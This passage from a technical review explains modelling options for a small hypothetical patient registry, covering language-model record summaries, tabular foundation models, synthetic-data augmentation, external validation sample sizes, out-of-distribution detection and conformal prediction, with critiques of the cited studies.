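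Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, went further and had a language model rewrite each record first. One version summarised the patient's risk factors and weighed them for the task at hand. The other extracted facts into a standard template. A text-embedding model then turned the result into numbers for a logistic regression. These are the average AUCs over the 15 tasks:

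| Input to the regression | 10 patients per class | All training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Summary with interpretation | 0.701 | 0.772 |
| Facts in a standard template | 0.649 | 0.763 |
| CLMBR-T representation | about 0.60 | 0.725 |
| Record as plain text | about 0.60 | about 0.70 |

CLMBR-T scored low with few labels even though it had been pretrained on 2.57 million patients from the same source as the test patients. The interpretation included in the summaries seems to explain much of the difference. When Demirel and colleagues removed phrases such as "elevated prior risk" from the summaries and kept the facts, performance fell with few patients but hardly changed with all of them.

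The comparison at the smallest size slightly favours the template, because the language model wrote each template after seeing 40 labelled patients, twice as many as the regression had. This does not affect the summaries, which the model wrote one patient at a time. Templates written from the task description alone also beat the older methods. But a language model can only supply knowledge that exists in text, and very little may have been written about a rare subtype.

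### Models pretrained on simulated tables

TabPFN, a *tabular foundation model*, brings in an assumption instead of patients or medical knowledge. Its developers generate huge numbers of artificial tables from random rules linking the columns, and train a transformer to predict hidden entries in one column from the rest of the table. A user then supplies the training patients and a new patient together, and the network outputs a forecast in one pass, with no further training. It approximates

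p(y|x, D) = Σ p(y|x, rule) · p(rule|D)

where each possible rule counts more if it fits the registry's data D and if the simulations produced it often. The method works well if relations between medical variables resemble the simulated ones.

The latest version, TabPFN-3, accepts up to a million rows, according to *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026). Its developers' report, *TabPFN-3* (2026), lists many medical applications where data are scarce, but readers can't tell from a list of successes how often a simpler method would have done as well.

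*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 against 0.828 on a diabetes dataset and 0.901 against 0.885 on a heart dataset, but these gains are smaller than the standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04. It did clearly worse on data from two intensive-care databases, scoring 0.792 against 0.819 and 0.759 against 0.792. Public diabetes and heart datasets usually have several hundred patients, similar to a registry of 600, so TabPFN is worth trying on such a registry but unlikely to improve the result much.

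### Transfer and meta-learning for table generators

Transfer learning normally reuses what a model learned from other data, and *meta-learning* trains a model on many related tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Apellániz, Arroyo Galende and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Cancer Research With Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Data Scenarios*, adapted both ideas to a variational autoencoder with only 100 training patients and no outside data. They produced starting parameters for a final model in three ways:

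- training on synthetic patients from a first model
- averaging the parameters of ten models trained with different seeds
- training one model on the pooled synthetic patients of all ten

They then trained the final model on the same 100 real patients. The data processing inequality means that these steps cannot add information about the population, but they can reduce the randomness of training, which was the main source of instability in the atrial fibrillation study.

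They measured the result with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. On survey data about heart disease, the divergence was 0.096 for a model trained on 10,000 people and 0.852 for one trained on 100. Averaging and pooling lowered the divergence from 0.852, but it stayed well above 0.096.

This difference barely showed up in tests of clinical usefulness. Classifiers trained on 100 real people were 60.1% accurate, compared with 63.1% for 10,000, and the ranges overlapped. Classifiers trained on synthetic people showed the same pattern. On three cancer datasets, survival forecasts were not significantly worse when the generator was trained on 100 patients instead of 1,524 to 3,223, and none of the three techniques significantly improved the forecasts.

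To explain why, Apellániz and colleagues removed the least important variables from the heart data one by one. Accuracy stayed at about 65% until fewer than five were left, so a generator can pass the test by getting only a handful of variables right. Predicting whether a person had health cover exposed more of the faults, with accuracy of 62.9% for the plain 100-person generator and 75.5% for the pooled version.

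Someone testing a generator for the registry should therefore use synthetic patients to predict each of the 40 variables in turn, as well as relapse. The divergence itself can't be estimated for the registry. Apellániz and colleagues needed 7,500 records to train the network that estimates it, so they left it out for their own cancer datasets.

### Building structure into the model

Some models make up for missing patients with assumptions about the disease. Suppose the builder assumes that kidney function declines at the same speed in both of the registry's subtypes, even if it starts from different levels. The model can then estimate the decline from all 600 patients instead of only the 30 with the rare subtype, which reduces the standard error for that subtype by a factor of about 4.5 (the square root of 20). If the speeds differ, the estimate for the rare subtype will be wrong despite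 its small standard error, and 30 patients may be too few to reveal the difference.

An assumption about geometry can be a weaker one of this kind. In *Generating Artificial Patients With Reliable Clinical Characteristics Using a Geometry-Based Variational Autoencoder*, Ferré, Allassonnière and colleagues (2025) used a model that learns how to measure distance in its latent space. It draws new points close to real patients, whereas an ordinary variational autoencoder draws them from the prior. This assumes that plausible patients lie between and around the known ones, much as SMOTE does. The team trained the model on 521 people preparing for an anaesthetic, with 85 variables each, and generated sets of 5,000 and 10,000 artificial patients.

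The smaller synthetic set had a fidelity score of 97.8%, and the larger one 94.6%. The score averages how well the synthetic data match the real data on three measures: the distributions of numerical variables, the distributions of categorical variables, and the correlations between numerical variables. It leaves out relations involving categorical variables, such as diagnoses and drugs. It was also calculated against the same 521 patients the model was trained on. The lower score for the larger set is unexplained; a bigger sample from the same model should match the real data at least as well.

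Three anaesthetists then tried to tell real patients from artificial ones in a balanced sample of 100. Ferré and colleagues report *kappa* scores of −0.12, 0.15 and 0.09, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect judgement. In a balanced sample, these scores mean that the anaesthetists were right about 44%, 58% and 55% of the time. They therefore found few patients who were obviously impossible.

Expert review cannot show that the mix of patients is right, because an expert sees one patient at a time. A collapsed model that produces too few patients with both anaemia and kidney disease would pass easily, since each of its patients is believable. The artificial patients were also further from the real ones than the real ones were from each other. Ferré and colleagues take this as evidence of confidentiality, but it could equally mean that the model fits the data poorly.

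The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare their model with any other generator and had no data on how patients fared after surgery. The study shows that such a model can run on data from 521 patients and produce believable individual patients.

### Adding synthetic patients to real ones

In *augmentation*, a builder adds synthetic patients to the real ones and trains a forecasting model on both. In *Synthetic Data Generation for Augmenting Small Samples*, Liu, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) drew samples of 20 to 50,000 records from 13 large health datasets, added varying numbers of synthetic records from four generators, and trained models based on decision trees. Augmentation helped mostly when the sample was small or medium-sized, the AUC without augmentation was low, the outcome was fairly balanced and the categorical variables had many possible values. The benefit disappeared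 above about 650 records in one simple dataset and above about 3,000 in a complex one. With large samples, augmentation sometimes made the models worse. None of the four generators was consistently best.

Liu and colleagues then tested seven small datasets, and the AUC rose in all of them, by 4.3% to 43.2% of its original value and by 15.6% on average. As a comparison, they also added copies of the real records. Five of the results were:

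| Dataset | Records | Original AUC | With synthetic records | With copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colposcopy image quality | 92 | 0.513 | 0.734 | 0.612 |
| Breast cancer, Portugal | 116 | 0.739 | 0.872 | 0.829 |
| Breast cancer, Yugoslavia | 277 | 0.714 | 0.745 | 0.673 |
| Lung surgery | 470 | 0.558 | 0.670 | 0.691 |
| Colorectal cancer, Denmark | 700 | 0.717 | 0.778 | 0.708 |

These gains are probably overstated. For each dataset, Liu and colleagues chose the generator and the number of synthetic records, from 7 to a million, that gave the best average AUC on the test folds, then reported that same AUC. With 92 records, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of at least 0.06, so the best of many attempts will look good partly by luck.

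Liu and colleagues argue that synthetic records help by making the training data more diverse. But in the lung and colorectal datasets the AUC rose even though their measure of added diversity was zero, and in three of the seven datasets, adding only copies of existing records improved on the original data. This suggests that part of the gain came from how the decision trees respond to a larger table. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* attributes the benefit of augmentation to *regularisation*, in which the generator smooths out chance patterns in the sample but introduces some bias. Logistic regression with coefficients shrunk towards zero regularises directly, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

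They also offer a formula for deciding whether to try augmentation:

score = 6.75 − 0.0000479·n − 0.0494·b + 0.000512·k − 7.63·AUC

Here n is the number of records, b is the ratio of the more common outcome to the rarer one, and k is the number of variables, counting a categorical variable once for each category beyond the first. A score above zero favours augmentation. The formula was right 76% of the time on datasets left out of the fitting.

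For relapse in the registry, n = 600, b = 540/60 = 9 and, if all the variables are numerical, k = 40. With an AUC of 0.75, the score is 0.57, which corresponds to a 64% chance that augmentation helps. Cutting the registry to 60 patients would raise the score by only 0.03, so in practice the formula predicts that augmentation will help whenever the AUC is below about 0.82. To check this prediction, the builder has to choose the generator and the amount of augmentation within each training fold and use the test fold only once.

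### Large general models or small tailored ones

The best argument for large general models is that they contain knowledge no small dataset could supply. With ten patients per class, predictions of new diagnoses based on Demirel and colleagues' summaries had an average AUC of 0.713, compared with 0.619 for decision trees trained on counts of medical codes. A general model can also interpret unfamiliar codes by reading their descriptions. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* reports that a language model did significantly better than CLMBR-T on some tasks in UK Biobank, and attributes this partly to the language model covering more of the vocabulary.

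The argument for tailored models is that clinical records contain patterns that general text does not. *EHR-R1* (2025) compares two versions of a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on up to 128 examples per task. The version already trained on health records reached an average AUC of 0.747, and the general one reached 0.600. In Demirel and colleagues' study, CLMBR-T was the best method for predicting intensive-care transfers, long stays and readmissions when trained on all the labels, with an AUC of 0.818 against 0.802 for the summaries. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for clinical models on tasks of this kind in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*.

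These results conflict less than they appear to. The general model that did badly was small, while Demirel and colleagues used a much larger commercial one, which had presumably learned more about medicine. The results also depend on the type of outcome, since general knowledge helps most in predicting diseases when few labels are available, while local records help most in predicting outcomes that depend on how a hospital works.

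None of these comparisons includes the easiest tailored model to build, a regression on five or six variables that clinicians have chosen. Their choice also brings in outside medical knowledge, so the large models' advantage over this regression could be much smaller than their advantage over code counts.

### Choosing for the example registry

| Task | Start with | Then try |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting relapse | Logistic regression with shrinkage on a few variables chosen by clinicians | TabPFN, or language-model summaries if the hospitals permit them |
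| Finding similar patients | Distances on the raw variables | An encoder pretrained on a larger system, judged by clinicians |
| Producing synthetic patients | A Gaussian copula, or SMOTE if the records stay in the hospital | A generator pretrained on another hospital's patients with the same variables |
| Estimating response in the rare subtype | The 30 patients plus published trials, discounted if they differ | More patients |

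The relapse forecast starts with a simple regression because the registry has only 60 relapses for 40 variables, or 1.5 per variable. Liu and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models often needed more than 200 events per variable to give stable results. The builder should put every candidate method through the five-part test used for the learning curve, and keep the regression unless another method beats it by the margin set for that test. Augmentation should be tested in the same way, since it is another means of regularising the forecast.

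Hackenberg and colleagues suggest that simple statistical models may have too little data only when there are fewer than a few dozen patients. By that standard, the full registry is large enough for these models, but the rare subtype is borderline, and no method in the table can replace more patients who have it. Hackenberg and colleagues also warn that collecting more data may still miss the group that matters. Halving the uncertainty in the subtype's response rate takes 90 more patients with the subtype. Only 5% of patients at the current two hospitals have it, so finding 90 there would require registering about 1,800 new people. The builder would do better to recruit the 90 through clinics that specialise in the subtype.

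## Testing the model on patients unlike those it was trained on

More patients with the rare subtype would probably come from specialist clinics, whose records may differ from those of hospitals A and B. To find out whether a model works in such places, the builder needs an *external test*, which evaluates the model on patients from a hospital, country or period that supplied no training data.

### What each kind of test detects

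| Test patients | What changes | Faults the test can expose |
|---|---|---|
| New patients, same hospitals and years | Only the individuals | Memorisation and overfitting |
| A later period | Treatments, coding rules, mix of patients | Reliance on practices that have since changed |
| Another hospital | Also laboratories, referrals, recording habits | Source effects from the training hospitals |
| Another country | Also the health system and the population | Reliance on national patterns of illness and care |

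The first and easiest test to pass uses held-out patients from the same network that supplied the training data. Waxler and colleagues evaluated Comet this way and left prospective tests and calibration within subgroups to future work, so their results are weak evidence about hospitals outside the network. Tests on data from a later period are harder, and the atrial fibrillation groups failed one.

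The order is only approximate, because two hospitals in one country can differ more than hospitals in two countries with similar health systems. An external test also misses any fault that both places share, such as the gaps common to the two Massachusetts hospital networks.

### A later period: DT-Transformer

Zhu and colleagues trained DT-Transformer on 1.7 million patients and tested it in two ways. In 99,903 patients held out of training, the median AUC for the next diagnosis was 0.871 across about 900 diseases. The other test used all 1,524,783 patients still alive at the end of 2022. The model received their records up to that date, skipped 2023 and forecast their first diagnoses of each disease in 2024. The median AUC across the diseases in this test was 0.713.

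Most of this fall came from forecasting further ahead. The next diagnosis came after a median of 42 days, while the 2024 diagnoses were one to two years away. In the held-out patients, the AUC also fell with distance:

| Forecast | DT-Transformer | Age and sex alone |
|---|---|---|
| Next diagnosis | 0.871 | 0.657 |
| 6 months ahead | 0.788 | 0.654 |
| 1 year ahead | 0.767 | 0.652 |
| 2 years ahead | 0.733 | 0.654 |
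| 3 years ahead | 0.706 | 0.650 |

The longer horizon alone would lower the AUC to between 0.733 and 0.767. The remaining gap of 0.02 to 0.05 could come from changes in medicine or coding by 2024, or from differences in how the two tests selected patients and diseases.

About 94% of the patients with usable histories had been in training, so most of the patients in the 2024 test had been too. Their 2024 diagnoses were not in the training data, but any memorisation of their earlier records could still have helped the model. A separate 2024 result for the held-out patients would show whether it did.

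Age and sex alone ranked patients by risk of death better than the model did, with an AUC of 0.716 against 0.693. With 7,674 deaths, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The model beat age and sex for 96% of diseases when predicting the next diagnosis, but for only 80% in the 2024 test. A model with a high average score can therefore still predict some outcomes worse than age and sex alone.

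The choice of test can also change which model looks best. Zhu and colleagues trained a second version that kept repeated diagnoses of the same disease. Compared with the first version, its AUC was 0.014 lower for the next diagnosis but 0.005 higher in the 2024 test.

They report that predicted yearly rates followed observed rates across several orders of magnitude. This is encouraging evidence of calibration, but over such a wide range, a forecast of half the true rate still looks close.

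### Another country: Delphi-2M in Denmark

Shmatko and colleagues applied Delphi-2M to 1.93 million people in Danish registries without retraining. The model received each person's diagnoses up to the start of 2016, skipped a year and forecast new diagnoses during 2017. The average AUC across 796 diagnoses was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a test of the same design on later UK Biobank data. Diseases that were easy to predict in one country tended to be easy to predict in the other, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two sets of AUCs.

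The true drop in performance from moving to Denmark could be slightly larger or smaller than 0.02. Most of the British test patients had also been in the training data, which may have raised the British figure. The Danish registries had no information on smoking, alcohol or body mass, so the model had less information about patients there.

Shmatko and colleagues also made the Danish data resemble the British data by including only people aged 50 to 80, keeping only the first record of each diagnosis and removing codes that did not occur in UK Biobank. The model could not have processed the removed codes anyway, but the result does not cover those diagnoses or younger Danes.

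The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk. Shmatko and colleagues report that predicted rates closely matched observed rates in British validation data, but the main text of their paper gives no calibration result for Denmark. Calibration may well differ there, because UK Biobank's volunteers in their early seventies died at about half the national rate. If Danes of that age die at a rate close to the British national one, a model calibrated to the volunteers would predict about half as many deaths as occur.

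### Other tests across hospitals and countries

A model moved to a new health system may be unable to use much of the data there. When Gao and colleagues applied their New York model to Stanford patients, differences in coding and vocabulary left only 25% of the data rows usable. Sun and colleagues moved a model from Taiwan to the United States and found that more than 20% of medical codes did not match. After they aligned the codes, their model needed only a few local examples to outperform the others they tested.

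Gao and colleagues tested their New York model, which was trained without any Stanford patients, on forecasting six first diagnoses in Stanford patients in the year after a hospital stay. It came close to the best locally trained model for hypertension (AUC 0.705 against 0.718) but not for pancreatic cancer (0.786 against 0.885). When trained on all the local training data, the best local model had a higher AUC for all six diagnoses. The comparison slightly favours the New York model because its figures come from whichever of its three versions did best on each disease in the test.

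Its risk estimates were poorly calibrated even in New York. Gao and colleagues corrected them with *Platt scaling*, which fits two numbers, a and b, to patients with known outcomes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · score

The average calibration error for five-year forecasts fell from 4.5 percentage points to 0.3, while the AUC stayed the same because the formula keeps patients in the same order. The correction used New York patients, so another hospital would need its own correction. Gao and colleagues recommend recalibrating the model on the population where it will be used.

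Recalibration cannot fix a model that no longer distinguishes between patients. *When Validation Fails* (2025) describes a model that predicted blood pressure from health records. Its R² was 0.248 at its own hospital, so it explained about a quarter of the variation between patients. In eICU, a database of intensive-care patients from many American hospitals, its R² was −0.115, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. Recalibration raised this only to 0.024, and a method for adapting the model to the new hospitals gave −0.141. The paper concludes that the barriers to transferring the model are fundamental, which is a strong claim to base on one outcome and 1,060 outside patients.

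The model in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) transferred better. Its median AUC across complications was 0.740 in internal tests. For kidney disease, its AUC was 0.694 in one outside dataset and 0.668 in another. Removing age or sex barely changed the internal result but had a larger effect on outside data, so an internal test can fail to show that a variable is needed.

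Disease groupings can transfer too. Einsiedler, Ledebur and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Multimorbidity Models Across Countries*, compared disease clusters in Austria and Denmark and found an adjusted Rand index of 0.998. Normalised mutual information was lower, at 0.88, possibly because the Rand index counts pairs, so a very large cluster can dominate it and hide disagreement about the small clusters that matter most to someone interested in a rare subtype.

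According to *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026), health-record models routinely lose substantial accuracy when moved between institutions. It also says that nobody has systematically studied how much two hospitals' patients must overlap before adapting an existing model works better than training a new one.

### How many patients an external test needs

Suppose a model trained only on hospital A forecasts kidney failure at hospital B, where 10 of the 100 patients develop it. If the AUC is 0.75, the 95% interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.93, so the model could be excellent or little better than guessing. For an AUC of A, with n₁ patients who have the outcome and n₀ who do not, a common formula for the squared standard error is

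[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). When a tenth of patients have the outcome and the AUC is 0.75, this gives:

| Patients with the outcome | All patients | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | ±0.18 |
| 100 | 1,000 | ±0.06 |
| 200 | 2,000 | ±0.04 |
| 800 | 8,000 | ±0.02 |

A test would therefore need at least 800 cases to measure a fall as small as Delphi-2M's for a single disease. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more, based on repeated sampling from a large dataset. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a similar rule of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, and preferably more than 250 of each, but finds that simulating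 the planned test is more reliable than such rules.

Calibration is also hard to judge in small samples. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* simulated 100 external tests of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 outcomes, and the calibration curves still varied widely. At hospital B, 10 cases among 100 patients are compatible with a true risk from about 5.5% to 17%, so an average forecast of 10% could be nearly twice the true risk or only about 60% of it.

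A small test can still reveal a large error. If the forecasts add up to 10 cases and 25 occur, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. But even a very large test at hospital B would measure the model's performance at only one hospital, so several medium-sized tests in different places are usually more informative.

### Separating a faulty model from unfamiliar patients

A model may do poorly at a new hospital because it is wrong even about familiar kinds of patient, or because the hospital has many *out-of-distribution patients*, of kinds that are rare or absent in the training data. To separate these explanations, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, train an autoencoder on the original hospitals' patients and use its reconstruction error for each new patient to measure how unfamiliar that patient is. The autoencoder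 should be trained on different patients than the forecasting model was, to avoid biasing the comparison.

They tried this on 10,693 patients who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. A logistic regression predicted death within 30 days, and each hospital in turn served as the external hospital. They measured error with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival).

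The model did worse at four external hospitals than in internal tests. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues weighted the external patients to resemble the original ones, the gap shrank or disappeared at three hospitals, which suggests that differences between the patients caused most of it there. The gap remained at the fourth, so the model itself may be less reliable than it appeared in internal tests.

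Prediction errors were markedly larger at all five hospitals for patients above the 90th percentile of unfamiliarity. This does not prove that the model was wrong about them, because the Brier score also rises with risk. A perfect forecast of risk p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is about 0.02 for a 2% risk and 0.07 for an 8% risk. If the unfamiliar patients were sicker, their scores would be higher anyway, so comparing predicted and observed deaths within the group is a better check. Deaths were also few, with only about 78 in total at one hospital where error rose sharply among the least familiar tenth of patients.

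### Why a model's own likelihood can mislead

Flagging patients whose records a generative model estimates to be improbable can miss patients unlike those it was trained on. When records contain many variables, even the most probable record can be one that almost never occurs.

Suppose the registry's 40 variables are independent and follow standard normal distributions. The log density of a record x is then

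log p(x) = −20 log(2π) − ½ Σxₖ²

For a patient who is exactly average on every variable, the sum is zero. For a typical patient it is about 40, since each squared value averages 1. The log density is therefore 20 units higher at the all-average record, so the density there is about 485 million times as high. Yet only about one patient in three million would have a sum below 10, because the region near the centre is so small.

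If a hospital orders few blood tests and the software fills the blanks with averages, the hospital's records move towards the centre of the distribution. The model can then assign these incomplete records a higher probability than complete records from the hospital it was trained on.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) made the problem widely known. A model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to its training images. In a later test on the same two datasets, the AUC for recognising the house numbers was 0.064, which means that when one image was taken from each dataset, the house number had the higher likelihood about 94% of the time.

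Differences in how much the data vary can produce this result, as can distance from the centre. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) shows that density can be very high around data that vary in only a few directions, even if the region containing them has almost no probability. Suppose one patient in 1,000 belongs to a group in which three variables have a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1. The density along each of those variables is 100 times as high, so the group's peak density is 100³/1,000, or about 1,000 times that of everyone else. The model would still generate such a patient only about once in 1,000 draws.

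One remedy is to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, test whether a likelihood is typical of those the model gives to familiar data. In the 40-variable example, typical log densities have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the all-average record stands out. But a patient with one value 6.3 standard deviations from the mean and 39 average values has squared deviations that sum to about 40, the same as a typical patient. The typicality test would miss this patient, although a range check on each variable would not.

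### Benchmarks on tables and medical records

Tables seem to cause fewer problems than images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a *normalising flow* on 47 tabular datasets. This is a generative model built from reversible steps that gives exact likelihoods. It detected anomalies with an average AUC of 0.858, the highest of 14 methods. The researchers attribute this to tables having fewer variables and weaker correlations than images.

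However, they count a dataset as a failure only if most other methods do clearly better than the flow. On one dataset, the flow's AUC was below 0.5, so a clinic using it would have a detector that was worse than guessing. This did not count as a failure because most other methods also scored below 0.5.

Medical records give a less favourable picture. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, compared detectors on the intensive-care databases eICU and MIMIC-IV. In the easy tests, the unfamiliar patients came from the other database. In the hard ones, they came from the same database but belonged to a group left out of training. These are some of the AUCs:

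| Detector | eICU model, MIMIC-IV patients | MIMIC-IV model, eICU patients | Other ethnic groups, eICU | Other care units, MIMIC-IV | Younger patients, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder error | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.551 | 0.794 | 0.568 |
| Normalising flow | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.611 | 0.318 | 0.516 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.584 | 0.740 | 0.554 |
| Forecasting network's confidence | 0.636 | 0.195 | 0.513 | 0.650 | 0.539 |

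The flow did much worse than chance at recognising patients from other care units, while most other detectors did clearly better. This appears to be the kind of failure Kim and colleagues found to be rare.

The near-perfect scores in the easy tests are less useful than they look. The variables included how often staff took each measurement, so a detector could tell databases apart by those frequencies. At a new hospital, such a detector would flag nearly every patient, which would show that the hospital is different but not which patients' forecasts are unreliable.

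The scores near 0.5 for younger patients are only partly a failure, because a 68-year-old's record may look much like a 72-year-old's, leaving little to detect. But detectors also missed obvious errors. When the researchers multiplied one variable by ten, the autoencoder's AUC was only about 0.8.

### Confidence, ensembles and distances

A forecasting network's confidence is a poor way to detect patients unlike those it was trained on, because many networks become more certain far from their training data. Suppose a network forecasts the log odds of relapse as −2 + z, where z is creatinine in standard deviations from the mean. At z = 2, the forecast probability is 50%. If someone enters creatinine in the wrong unit and z becomes 20, it rises to over 99.99%.

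An *ensemble* is a set of models trained with different seeds or samples, and its detector flags patients on whom the models disagree. If five models forecast 5%, 15%, 30%, 50% and 70%, there is little reason to trust the average of 34%. However, models don't always disagree where they had little training data. Five models with creatinine effects between 0.8 and 1.2 would all forecast above 99.99% for a patient whose creatinine is at z = 20. Models would also agree if they had all learned the same source effect. An ensemble can still improve forecasts. In the cancer laboratory study, removing the ensemble lowered the internal median AUC by 0.037.

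Distance-based scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance or the distance to the nearest training patients, do not have this problem with extreme values. They did much better than confidence in the easy tests, but they depend on distance reflecting medically relevant differences. The Mahalanobis distance also tends to be smaller for the patients used to estimate its covariance matrix. With the registry's 40 variables, 480 training patients and normally distributed values, the average squared distance would be about 40 for those patients and 44 for new patients from the same population. The builder should therefore set the threshold on held-out patients, or the detector will flag too many people.

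Measuring distance in a three-dimensional latent space reduces this problem, but the encoder may not capture whatever makes a patient unusual and may place them among ordinary ones. Checking reconstruction error as well is safer, though it also has limits in a small dataset. Azizmalayeri and colleagues warn that generative models may be hard to use to detect such patients when samples are small or very mixed.

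Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* for choosing a detector by testing it on the dataset in question. In the registry, the builder could retrain the model without the 30 rare-subtype patients and check whether the detector ranks them as less familiar than held-out patients with the common subtype. With about 115 held-out common-subtype patients, an AUC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about ±0.11, which is precise enough to distinguish the detector from a useless one but not to choose between two good ones.

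### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives each patient a set of possible outcomes that should contain the true one a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. For a yes-or-no outcome, You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, use these steps:

1. Take n *calibration patients* with known outcomes who played no part in training.
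2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred.
3. Calculate 0.9 × (n + 1), round up to get r, and use the r-th smallest score as the threshold q.
4. For a new patient, include every outcome whose score would be no higher than q.

With 100 calibration patients, r is 91. If q is 0.6, a patient with a 20% forecast of relapse gets the set "no relapse", because relapse would score 0.8, which is above q. A patient with a 50% forecast gets both outcomes, because both score 0.5, and the clinician can see that the forecast does not rule out either outcome.

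The 90% guarantee holds even for a bad model, but it requires the calibration patients and new patients to be *exchangeable*, as they are when both are random samples from the same population. Patients at a new hospital may not meet this condition. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), the sets contained the true outcome 97% of the time in the original population but only 22–25% of the time in another. The study recommends monitoring for such a drop in coverage as a warning. But coverage can't be measured until the outcomes are known, so for relapse within a year, the warning would come a year after the predictions.

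Coverage can also be high for trivial reasons. Since 90% of the registry's patients do not relapse, answering "no relapse" for everyone would reach the target and miss every relapse. Setting a separate threshold for each outcome corrects this but needs enough cases. The rare-subtype patients had only four relapses, so r would be 5, more than the number of scores. The method then includes relapse among the possible outcomes for every patient with the subtype, whatever the model forecasts.

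You et al. set separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement. They tested this method across 82 hospitals in eICU and six care units in MIMIC-IV, with three forecasting models in each dataset. They measured the gap between actual and target coverage in the worse-served group. The method reduced this gap in all six settings, by a median of 1.9 percentage points, but thresholds based on three levels of predicted risk left a smaller gap in five of the six.

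Evaluating the eICU hospitals separately shrank the benefit for all three models and turned it into a loss for one, partly because errors at different hospitals can cancel out in pooled results. If coverage is 80% at one hospital and 100% at another of the same size, pooled coverage is exactly the promised 90%, even though coverage at the first hospital is 10 points too low. Another approach is to weight the calibration patients so that they resemble the new hospital's patients. This requires accurate weights and assumes that patients with the same record have the same risk in both places.

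### What to do with flagged patients

Suppose 20 of 1,000 new patients are truly unlike the training data and a detector catches 12 of them. If its threshold is the 95th percentile of familiar patients, it will also flag about 49 of the other 980, so only a fifth of the flags will be correct. The response therefore has to be acceptable for ordinary patients too:

1. Check the record for a wrong unit, a wrong code or values that the software filled in.
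2. If the record is correct, withhold the forecast, tell the clinician which variables were unusual, and let care proceed as it would without the model.
3. Record the flag and the eventual outcome, because these patients are especially useful for retraining.
4. Count the flags by hospital and subgroup.

When few patients are out-of-distribution, as at two of the five Dutch hospitals, Azizmalayeri and colleagues would use the model as it is and withhold forecasts for those patients. At the other three hospitals, a substantial share of patients were out-of-distribution, and they recommend adapting the model by recalibrating or retraining it. The same applies if the flagged patients are concentrated in one group. A detector that flags most patients with a rare subtype may be working correctly, but withholding their forecasts would leave the people with the fewest treatment data without any.

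The model's prediction can still be wrong for a patient whom these detectors do not flag. The detectors compare only records, so they cannot detect when patients with the same record start to have different outcomes. For example, if a new hospital uses a better drug that is not among the registry's 40 variables, its patients' records may look just like those in the training data, yet the patients may relapse half as often as the model predicts. Detecting this error would require outcome data from that hospital.

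## Judging conclusions drawn from the model's output

An error in the training records takes a different form in each use of a model, so people who see only the output may not recognise it. Half the patients in the example registry have fatigue, but the records show 25%, because hospital A notes it only when a patient complains. A model fitted to those records can pass the error on in four ways:

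- *Synthetic patients.* About 25% of them have fatigue. With 6,000 synthetic patients, the usual 95% interval runs from about 24% to 26%, which looks precise and excludes the true rate.
- *Subgroups.* A "low-fatigue type" of the disease may consist mostly of hospital A's patients.
- *Forecasts.* If patients who complain are sicker than those who only say yes when asked, recorded fatigue at hospital A predicts relapse more strongly. Forecasts may then be too high at a new hospital that asks everyone.
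- *Treatment simulations.* Deleting fatigue from a record lowers the forecast risk, so a drug that only relieves fatigue may appear to prevent relapse.

Generating more output does not correct these errors. Using synthetic patients also introduces a statistical error, even if every training record is accurate.

### False precision

As with the rare subtype's response rate, the mean of m synthetic patients contains two independent chance errors, one from the n real patients and one from drawing the synthetic ones. If the model reproduces the real patients' mean exactly, the variances σ²/n and σ²/m add up to

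σ²(1/n + 1/m)

Standard software treats the m synthetic rows as real patients and counts only σ²/m. The true standard error is therefore larger than the reported one by a factor of

√(1 + m/n)

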